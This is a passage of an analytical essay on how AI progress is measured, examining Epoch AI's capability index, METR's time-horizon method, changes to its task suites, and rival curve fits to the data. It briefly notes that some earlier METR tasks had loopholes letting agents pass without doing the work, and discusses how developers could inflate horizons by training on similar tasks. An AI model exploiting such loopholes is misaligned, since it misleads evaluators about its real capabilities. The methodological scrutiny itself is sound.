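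A single benchmark that covers both sides of the break is more informative, because joining different tests can't have caused a change in its trend. One such benchmark is OTIS Mock AIME, the mathematics test discussed earlier. Its best score rose by 2.4 logistic units in the 16 months to July 2024 and by 4.5 units in the next 13 months. Even allowing for the rounding of GPT-4's 1% score, the later pace was roughly two to three times the earlier one. This comparison still depends on the logistic curve, particularly at low scores, but progress in competition mathematics probably did speed up. Whether AI progress in general sped up by as much is less clear, as Epoch AI also notes. The three measures that accelerated centre on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models heavily.

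### Replies and possible checks

People who work on these measures seem to disagree with Lewis less than one might expect. One commenter on the essay wrote that basically everyone who works on them agrees with it. Another objected that a straight line on the index and an exponential rise in time horizons are the same progress in different units, but Lewis had made that point too. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to index points, but it still treats a change in the index's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, an inference Lewis disputes.

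The discussion around the essay has produced several ideas for testing the 2024 result:

- Refit the index using only benchmarks with similar slopes, so that a shift towards steeper tests can't affect the trend.
- Refit it using only benchmarks that can separate models on both sides of the 2024 break.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that already existed when it came out, since nobody could have designed those with that model in mind.
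- Bend the benchmarks' curves by different amounts in invented data, to find out how much bending it takes to create or remove a doubling of pace.

If the acceleration disappeared when an analyst switched to another reasonable curve, that would be strong evidence against it. Lewis doubts that the subset tests would be as decisive, because each one discards data from an already sparse table, and the added noise could hide an acceleration. In replies to readers, Lewis guessed that the acceleration would remain under a different curve and shrink only mildly with older benchmarks.

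Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that its separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering cannot be used to assess long-term trends. This is because Epoch takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and rescales the results to match it.

If benchmarks had equal slopes, one extra unit of capability would also multiply the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7, on every benchmark. Equal steps on the index would then have a definite meaning, at least for tests that follow the logistic curve. Lewis replies that this would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, which could be related to their ability at real work in almost any way that keeps the models in the same order. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two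 at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

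## METR's time horizons and the choice of tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. These time horizons have risen in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis since GPT-2 in 2019. METR estimates them from a particular list of tasks, which it changed in January 2026 and again in November. Those changes, and several reanalyses of METR's data, help to show how far the line's level, slope and straightness depend on the tasks.

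### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them as they work on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

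AI agents attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. Barry gives the formula in a March 2026 note for METR:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

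Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon (h) of two hours and a slope (β) of 0.86. The curve predicts that it will succeed on 64% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 24 minutes, which is a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), found roughly the same ratio for real models.

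METR doesn't use release dates in the fit, only when it plots the horizons, so the method doesn't build in the exponential rise. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but don't dispute that rise.

At the task length of its 50% horizon, an AI agent succeeds about half the time on average, but it doesn't have an even chance on every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of the pairings of one AI with one task, all the attempts had the same outcome, compared with the 60% or so expected if attempts were independent. A horizon therefore depends mostly on which tasks of a given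 length an agent can do, so swapping a few tasks can change the horizon even if the agent stays the same.

### How many tasks make a doubling

The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, which take people between about one second and 30 hours. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, so the range covers about 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, there would be about 14 per doubling.

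When METR fits its curve, the predicted number of successes over the whole suite equals the actual number. (Strictly, these are weighted counts, because METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.) If an agent solves 14 more tasks than its predecessor, the curve must move right until it predicts 14 more successes. On the evenly spaced suite, that takes one doubling, so the horizon goes from, say, one hour to two. Where the tasks are half as dense, the same 14 tasks take two doublings, so the horizon goes from one hour to four.

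This arithmetic explains a remark by Lewis, the critic of the Epoch index, that the time horizon is roughly exponential in the total score. If there are d tasks per doubling, solving n more tasks multiplies an agent's horizon by 2^(n/d). A straight line on METR's chart therefore means that the total score has risen by about the same number of tasks each year, at least where the tasks are evenly spaced.

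Uneven spacing doesn't necessarily distort the estimate. If human time determined exactly how hard a task was for an AI, an agent whose horizon doubled would solve 14 more tasks in the dense stretch and seven more in the sparse one, and the estimate would be right in both. The estimate is distorted when agents solve more tasks for reasons other than a longer horizon. For example, a developer might train its model on one kind of security puzzle, and the model might then solve seven more tasks of that kind. Those seven tasks would add half a doubling to the estimated horizon in the dense stretch and a whole doubling in the sparse one.

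*How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of the best models of 2025. That is seven tasks per doubling of task length, so solving two more would lengthen a model's horizon by about 22%. A developer could shift its result that much unintentionally by training on similar tasks.

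Kwa, a main author of the original paper, accepted much of this criticism in a later note for METR. The team had preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones. Kwa thinks this was fine at first but became a problem as models improved and METR ran short of tasks longer than two hours.

Kwa also mentions a subtler form of selection, which is that METR, like most benchmark designers, mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in one or two years. METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and to AI, but a task that looks feasible for the next generation of models may be easier for AI than a typical task of its length. If designers kept adding such tasks at the long end of the suite, horizons would rise on roughly the schedule the designers expected. This could make a trend both steep and smooth. There is no direct evidence that it did, and testing it would require a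 set of long tasks chosen without regard to what AI could do.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues instead that the logarithmic scale matters more than the logistic curve. Any method that takes the midpoint between the tasks an agent nearly always solves and those it nearly always fails would give about the same horizon. But it seems circular to assume that log task length is the natural measure of competence and then find that competence rises in a straight line.

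This complaint seems right about capability, for the reasons Stevens gave about interval scales, but it isn't right about hours. If the best horizon had grown by one hour a year, from one hour to two, three and four, the score on a suite with tasks spaced evenly on a log scale would have risen by 14 tasks, then eight, then six, and the line would have bent. METR's data could have shown such a bend but didn't.

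### Two changes of suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite, version 1.0, with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, including 26 that got a new human completion time. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, so each now has results from two overlapping sets of tasks.

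| | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year if they double every 165 days, and 6.9-fold if they double every 131 days. METR says that progress is 20% more rapid on the new suite. That is roughly the percentage by which the doubling time shrank, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

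The line became steeper because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55%, 29% and 11%. GPT-5 was 4.7 doublings ahead of the earlier GPT-4 version on suite 1.0 and 5.9 doublings ahead on suite 1.1. Both comparisons use the same two models, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

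METR also switched testing software at the same time. The switch had some effect on individual models, but METR ran three models on the new suite with both programs and got very similar horizons. METR tested the earlier GPT-4 version on the new tasks with the old software, so the switch can't explain the 35% fall in that model's horizon, though random variation between runs may explain part of it. The two trend fits also use slightly different sets of models, which could account for some of the change in the doubling time.

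METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It also notes that the new doubling time is inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR acknowledges that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, 53 of them in altered form. Replacing about a third of the suite moved the estimate almost to the edge of the interval.

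The new suite made the individual estimates more precise. On suite 1.0, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and on suite 1.1 it was 2.3 times. But models soon became too capable for suite 1.1 as well. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

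The longer tasks arrived in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, but the updated chart still shows some capabilities growing exponentially. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the exponential rise applies to work that a program can check, and a suite with more tasks that depend on judgment would probably give today's models shorter horizons.

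### How high the line is

The number of hours METR reports for a particular model depends heavily on the task suite and on how METR handles the human completion times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons, allowing for error in the human times. METR ignores attempts that people failed or gave up on. Counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%, because a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. Kwa had defended leaving them out, arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler also found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

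METR thinks its human times are probably too long in one respect. The people it hires start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and someone who already knew it would be faster.

Near the top of the suite, the estimated horizon also depends on the slope of the fitted curve. Suppose the tasks are evenly spaced and stop at 30 hours, and an agent's total score is fixed. A shallow curve predicts some successes on tasks longer than 30 hours, but the suite has no such tasks, so the curve has to sit further to the right to reach the same total. The same total might give a horizon of 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, but 6.3 hours with a slope of 1.2.

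Barry found this effect in the data for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR puts at 12 hours. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's record had improved. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Noise in the human times could also have inflated the Opus 4.6 figure, and correcting for it might lower the estimate by 25–40%, though Barry is very unsure about that.

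Each of these choices usually leaves the estimate within METR's very wide confidence interval. Barry considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than all of them, often a factor of two in each direction. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, because the suite has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses.

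The 80% horizon is less certain still. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The analysis also finds that correcting for this changes forecast dates by no more than about a year, because the correction lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope much. Barry's alternative curves instead raise the 80% horizon, at most doubling it.

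It is also unclear what the hours mean outside the suite. Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that people read far too much into the chart. METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than paid work, and found that agents do worse on messier ones. In follow-up work on other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

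In a more recent comparison with real work, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their models complete with 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart by way of the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure the extrapolated horizons directly. But a gap that large would be hard to explain by extrapolation alone, and it fits with what METR has found about messy tasks.

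All the models face the same tasks with the same listed lengths. Wrong lengths can shift the chart's axis or stretch parts of it, but they can't make later models solve more tasks than earlier ones. In the discussion that followed Witkin's article at Transformer, one defender of the critique went further and said that readers should learn nothing from the chart because it is too noisy to show any detail, which seems too strong.

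### How steep it is

The slope is more reliable than the level because many errors cancel out when the slope is calculated. If every measured human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. On a logarithmic axis, the whole line would move up by one doubling, but the doubling time would stay the same.

An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Kwa points out that METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks took half as long as METR estimates, and the error grew gradually along the scale, the tasks would span 12 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time would lengthen by about 8%. This agrees fairly well with ErnestScribbler's result that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the human times.

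That analysis leaves out a bias that could matter more. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, the listed times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

The shortest tasks in the suite have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate. The 2025 paper found that the rate from 2023 to 2025, measured without its set of very short tasks, was within 11% of the rate for the whole period from 2019. Kwa argues that it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But half a second is 15.1 doublings below Opus 4.5's original estimate and three seconds is 12.5 below, so a line through only those two models would be about a fifth steeper with the half-second figure. A fit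 through all the models would change less.

The recent part of the slope is much less certain than the long-run average. It covers fewer doublings, so an error at one end is a larger share of the total, and the horizon estimates for the newest models depend on the tasks with the least reliable timings. Only five of the 31 long tasks in suite 1.1 have measured human completion times. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose the long tasks take half as long as METR estimated, and this halves the horizon of Opus 4.5. Its gap from the earlier GPT-4 version would shrink from 6.5 doublings to 5.5, and the doubling time between them would lengthen by 18%.

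The early evidence for faster growth was also thin. *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, its estimate used only six data points.

METR has already found one small artifact in the slope of the trend. Until March 2026, its fitting program included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Barry explains that this tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Both sets of doubling times in the table above predate the correction, so they may all be a little too short, but the comparison between the suites is still fair.

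Changing the tasks has affected the doubling time more than changing the human completion times. Varying the human times, as ErnestScribbler did, changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but moving from task suite 1.0 to 1.1 shortened it by about 20% for the period since 2023. So "about four months" is a reasonable summary of the doubling time since 2023 on this kind of work, but a different set of tasks could easily change it by a month.

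### How straight it is

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks in suite 1.1. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a curve that can bend but can't go down, and used the same curve for all the AIs. In their second model, they also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

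The curve they found is close to a straight line for most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. So going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the tasks into five groups by family and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models beat a version of METR's formula on all 12, and that version beat METR's published method on 11. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for those AIs are outside METR's original 95% intervals.

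Suppose, as an invented example, that ability rises steadily and the horizon usually doubles every six months. Going from two minutes to 30 takes 3.9 doublings, or normally about 23 months. If that stretch is flat, so that each doubling needs only a fifth of the usual gain in ability, the horizon will cross it in less than five months. A correct chart would show a sudden leap, even though ability never changed pace. A method that assumed all doublings were equally hard would produce a much straighter line.

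Something like this seems to have happened in METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each AI's ability, rescaled but not converted into human time. The points were almost identical to METR's horizons, and visibly closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. METR's line may therefore be a better record of steady growth in ability, measured on a logistic scale like Epoch's, than of steady growth in hours.

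This also fits Lewis's point about total scores. In a version of METR's formula where all agents share one slope, an agent's estimated ability depends only on its weighted total score. Solving a ten-minute task counts as much as solving a ten-hour task with the same weight. The listed human times are mostly used to convert that total into hours, and the formula makes that conversion a straight line.

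Changing the suite had less effect on how straight the trend was. METR fitted a line to the whole period from 2019 using the new suite's results, but kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it hadn't retested those models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the points were slightly further from a straight line than before. The unchanged doubling time is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three old estimates anchor the early end of the line.

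Whether the trend in time horizons stays straight now depends on tasks that take people days or weeks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the near-linear relationship between time and difficulty to continue for longer tasks. If difficulty rises little with task length in this range, horizons could rise from days to months after a modest improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall while the models kept improving at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time alongside the horizons, which would help readers distinguish a change in the models from a change in how difficulty relates to time.

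## Fitting rival curves to the time-horizon data

Even if METR's time horizons are all correct, they don't determine the shape of growth. A curve that levels off, an exponential and a curve that grows faster than exponentially can all pass close to the same points and diverge only later. Two reanalyses argued this in February 2026, and results from newer AI models have since ruled out some of the curves.

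### Why METR chose an exponential

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of METR's original paper, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

ln h = a + b × (release date).

The fitted doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, quote an R-squared of 0.98 for METR's line and dispute what it proves. Because the horizons span about 12 doublings, a line with a typical error of half a doubling can still have an R-squared of 0.98.

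METR compared the exponential with other curves. Growth by a constant number of minutes per year fits poorly. Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). A straight line between those two points would give GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 73 minutes. An exponential through the same points gives seven minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian estimate that GPT-4's horizon was four minutes.

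METR also rejected a hyperbola, h = C/(T − t), which reaches infinity at the date T. On this curve each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The exponential fitted much better for models up to March 2025. But this rules out only one very steep kind of faster-than-exponential growth, and gives little evidence about curves on which the doubling time shrinks gradually.

The remaining candidate was a logistic curve, or sigmoid, this time with the release date along the bottom. METR calls it a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing, and adds that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The second reason seems stronger to me than the first would be alone, and some algebra shows why:

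σ(x) = e^x × (1 − σ(x)).

A sigmoid that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential it started on. If the best horizon is two hours, a ceiling of 40 hours would have lowered it by about six minutes so far, and a ceiling of 400 hours by 36 seconds. Nobody can measure horizons that precisely, so the data can't exclude a distant ceiling, although they could reveal a near one.

### A turning point in June 2025

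Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where the gain in minutes per month starts to shrink, was 6 June 2025. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth are, and did not intend the fit as a rigorous forecast. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

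A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling the time horizon there roughly estimates the plateau. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) copies figures from METR's evaluations that put o3 at 92 minutes, somewhat below the paper's estimate, and Grok 4 at 110 minutes. Those models came out in April and July 2025, on either side of the inflection point, so half the ceiling would be about 100 minutes and the full ceiling a little over three hours.

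The sigmoid seems to fit far better than METR's line. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for the exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimize errors in logarithms. Judging both in minutes favours the sigmoid, as two invented data points show:

| | Early model | Late model | Mean squared error in minutes | Mean squared error in doublings |
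|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 4 min | 160 min | | |
| Curve A | 4 min | 120 min | 800 | 0.09 |
| Curve B | 12 min | 158 min | 34 | 1.26 |

Curve B puts the early model's horizon at three times its actual value, but that is an error of only eight minutes. Curve A matches the early model and is 25% too low on the late one, an error of 40 minutes that dominates the total once the errors are squared. B's total squared error is less than a twentieth of A's when measured in minutes, but about 15 times A's when measured in doublings.

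Neither measure is wrong in itself. Someone who only cares about predicting the next model's horizon in minutes might reasonably give the recent models most of the weight. But a comparison in minutes is almost no help in judging whether growth was exponential from 2019 to 2023, when all the horizons were short. An error of five minutes is 150 times GPT-2's horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair" and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

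The doubling times were also getting shorter, which doesn't fit this sigmoid. A sigmoid's percentage growth rate falls from the start, and by the turning point a doubling takes twice as long as it did at first. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025. The comparison is noisy and uses only a handful of models, but a plateau already under way should have lengthened the doubling time.

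### Waves that multiply

The other proposal in the paper gives a reason to expect a plateau. Ge and colleagues split a model's horizon into a base ability and an added ability to reason, and multiply them:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning terms each follow their own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term counts only for models trained to reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning took over just as those gains were running out.

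They support the idea with a theorem about multiplying several sigmoids that are equally steep and have evenly spaced turning points. Before the first turning point, every sigmoid grows exponentially, so the product does too, at the sum of their growth rates. Between the first turning point and the last, the sigmoids level off one at a time, and the product grows more and more slowly. After the last turning point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

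If two factors each grow tenfold a year before levelling off at different times, their product grows a hundredfold a year at first, then about tenfold, and then stops growing. On a logarithmic chart, the product's curve bends downwards throughout, so it can't show a speed-up like the one METR measured from 2024. It also doesn't stay straight for long once the first factor has started to level off.

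The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted behaves differently because of the "1 +". The reasoning term multiplies the horizon by almost exactly 1 until reasoning starts to matter, so it can add growth late. In an invented example, two waves each raise the horizon 16-fold. Each wave multiplies it by 1 + 15σ((t − m)/6), where t is the month and m, the turning point, is 12 for one wave and 36 for the other.

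| Month | First wave multiplies by | Second wave multiplies by | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 14.2 | 2.8 | 39.6 |
| 36 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 134 |
| 48 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 227 |

The product grows 3.7-fold in each of the first two years. An analyst at month 24 would see an almost perfect exponential, although the first wave was nearly over. Growth is still 3.4-fold in the third year, but it falls to 1.7-fold in the fourth, and the product can never exceed 256. A third wave centred on month 60 would extend the exponential trend for another two years.

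So a straight line on METR's chart could reflect a series of separate advances, each of which leveled off. The line would then continue only if another advance on the scale of reasoning arrives, which Ge and colleagues say can be judged only from knowledge of the field. This seems right, but it also means that the plateau comes from assuming two waves, a number that wasn't derived from the data.

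The reported errors don't provide good evidence for sigmoid growth either. Ge and colleagues take it as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible that a version of their model with two exponentials in place of the two sigmoids has an error of 2,875. But shrinking that version's reasoning term to almost nothing turns it into a single exponential like METR's, which has an error of 340, so the two-exponential version could have had a much lower error. It probably scored badly because they fitted these models to the agents' passes and failures and then scored them on horizons in minutes.

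### Four shapes and one set of data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoided much of this problem by fitting every curve in the same way. Moss built a single Bayesian item response model of the task results, in which AI models' ability follows a chosen curve over time, rather than estimating each horizon and then drawing a line through the estimates. Task difficulty in this model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so a linear rise in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially.

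Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating S-curve. To compare them, Moss used a score for how well each one predicts results left out of the fit. The four scores were within about six points of each other, which Moss treats as a tie. The forecasts were much further apart:

| Ability over time | Mean date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Mean date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
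|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

AI Futures, a forecasting group, has used the 125-year threshold for an AI that automates coding. It is 10.6 doublings beyond one month. Those doublings take 46 months on the straight line, which agrees with Moss's fitted doubling time of 4.3 months, and 25 months on the quadratic, or about 2.4 months each. The choice of shape moves the mean date by 10 months at the one-month threshold and by two and a half years at the 125-year threshold. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as known exactly.

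The power law gave no support to growth slower than exponential. The saturating curve could still fit equally well because a curve with a ceiling can stay close to an exponential until late, as the algebra above showed. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

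Kwa replied that METR has results going back to 2019, and guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be the exponential and a power law slightly faster than exponential. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models. The curves' scores were even closer, within about three points of each other, but the older models added a kink to the data that no single smooth curve fits well.

The argument over 80% horizons is mainly about the level of the trend line, not its shape. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons, almost the same as for 50% horizons. But the shape affects how far a change in level moves the forecast. Moss's correction for the varied difficulty of tasks, which Kwa and Barry dispute, delays the projected date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the straight line but only 11 on the quadratic, because the quadratic rises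 faster.

### What later models ruled out

There was already evidence against the June 2025 turning point when Ge and colleagues released their preprint, dated 9 February 2026. On 19 December 2025, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, at nearly five hours on the same task suite that they used. Their data stop one model earlier. Still, a single noisy estimate above their curve's three-hour ceiling could have been luck.

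Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February, with a horizon of about 12 hours and, according to Cotra, a lower confidence bound of 5.3 hours. METR had by then switched to a new task suite, which had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the three-hour ceiling by the same percentage only brings it to about five hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May, with a horizon beyond the 16 hours that the suite could measure reliably. Horizons therefore did not plateau at three hours, or even at five.

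Ge and colleagues had also suggested that growth might be linear in hours, and this failed too. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon rose by 45 minutes in just under four months. At that pace, it would have reached about three and a half hours in February 2026.

Their two-wave model is harder to judge, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and levels off only after that. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update showed continued exponential growth, which counts against a plateau in mid-2026. It doesn't refute the general idea, since anyone can move the second turning point later or add a third wave. The idea can't be tested without a stated ceiling or date.

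METR's long-run exponential was also too slow. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling every 207 days gives just under five hours for February 2026. Moss's faster exponential, which doubles every 4.3 months, does better. Starting from METR's current estimate of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, it gives about seven hours for Opus 4.6, which is below METR's estimate but well inside the interval. It gives 12 hours by early May, but METR's suite can't measure how far above that Mythos Preview was.

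Some of the steeper curves have failed too. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post read the faster-than-exponential line in the *AI 2027* scenario as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was then 25 minutes, and Kwa later gave 42 minutes for what was probably Opus 4.5. The data have not ruled out gentler curves, including Moss's quadratic and power law.

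The best evidence for a continuing speed-up comes from outside the time-horizon data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's main estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. If better AI keeps speeding up the work that produces it, the doubling time should keep shrinking. But the assessment covers only one company, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

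A one-time change of pace would also look like acceleration for a while. Ho and colleagues point out that the 1.95-fold break in their index is close to the 1.75-fold increase implied by METR's doubling time falling from seven months to four. Two exponentials joined at a break would have a constant doubling time after the break, while a quadratic's doubling time would keep getting shorter. The early 2026 results are too imprecise to distinguish the two curves.

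It would be harder still to tell whether faster growth would reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a quantity grows faster than exponentially if its rate of increase rises more than in proportion to its size, but that this alone doesn't make it infinite at any finite date. For example, a quantity A that grows at a rate of A² reaches infinity at a finite date, while one that grows at a rate of A × ln A never does, though its doubling time keeps shrinking. The data would hardly distinguish the two kinds of growth near the border between them. The paper also warns against using time horizons to look for growth to infinity, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite. An agent that succeeded at more than half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon but could still fail at many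 of them.

The data also fit slower curves, if the slowdown comes late enough. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can't keep growing faster than the rest of the budget. The November update shows no slowdown, but the predicted period isn't over. A saturating curve with a ceiling of, say, 200 hours would have been only about 6% below an exponential at Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours.

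## Trend lines drawn only through the best models

Epoch AI, METR, and Ge and colleagues all fit their main trend lines to models that set a record when they came out. Such a line follows a running maximum, the highest score so far. If five successive models score 40, 52, 47, 50 and 61, the running maximum is 40, 52, 52, 52 and 61. A running maximum can never fall, and a chart that plots only the record-setters also leaves out the flat stretch, so readers see three rising points and can't tell that two models scored lower than an earlier one.

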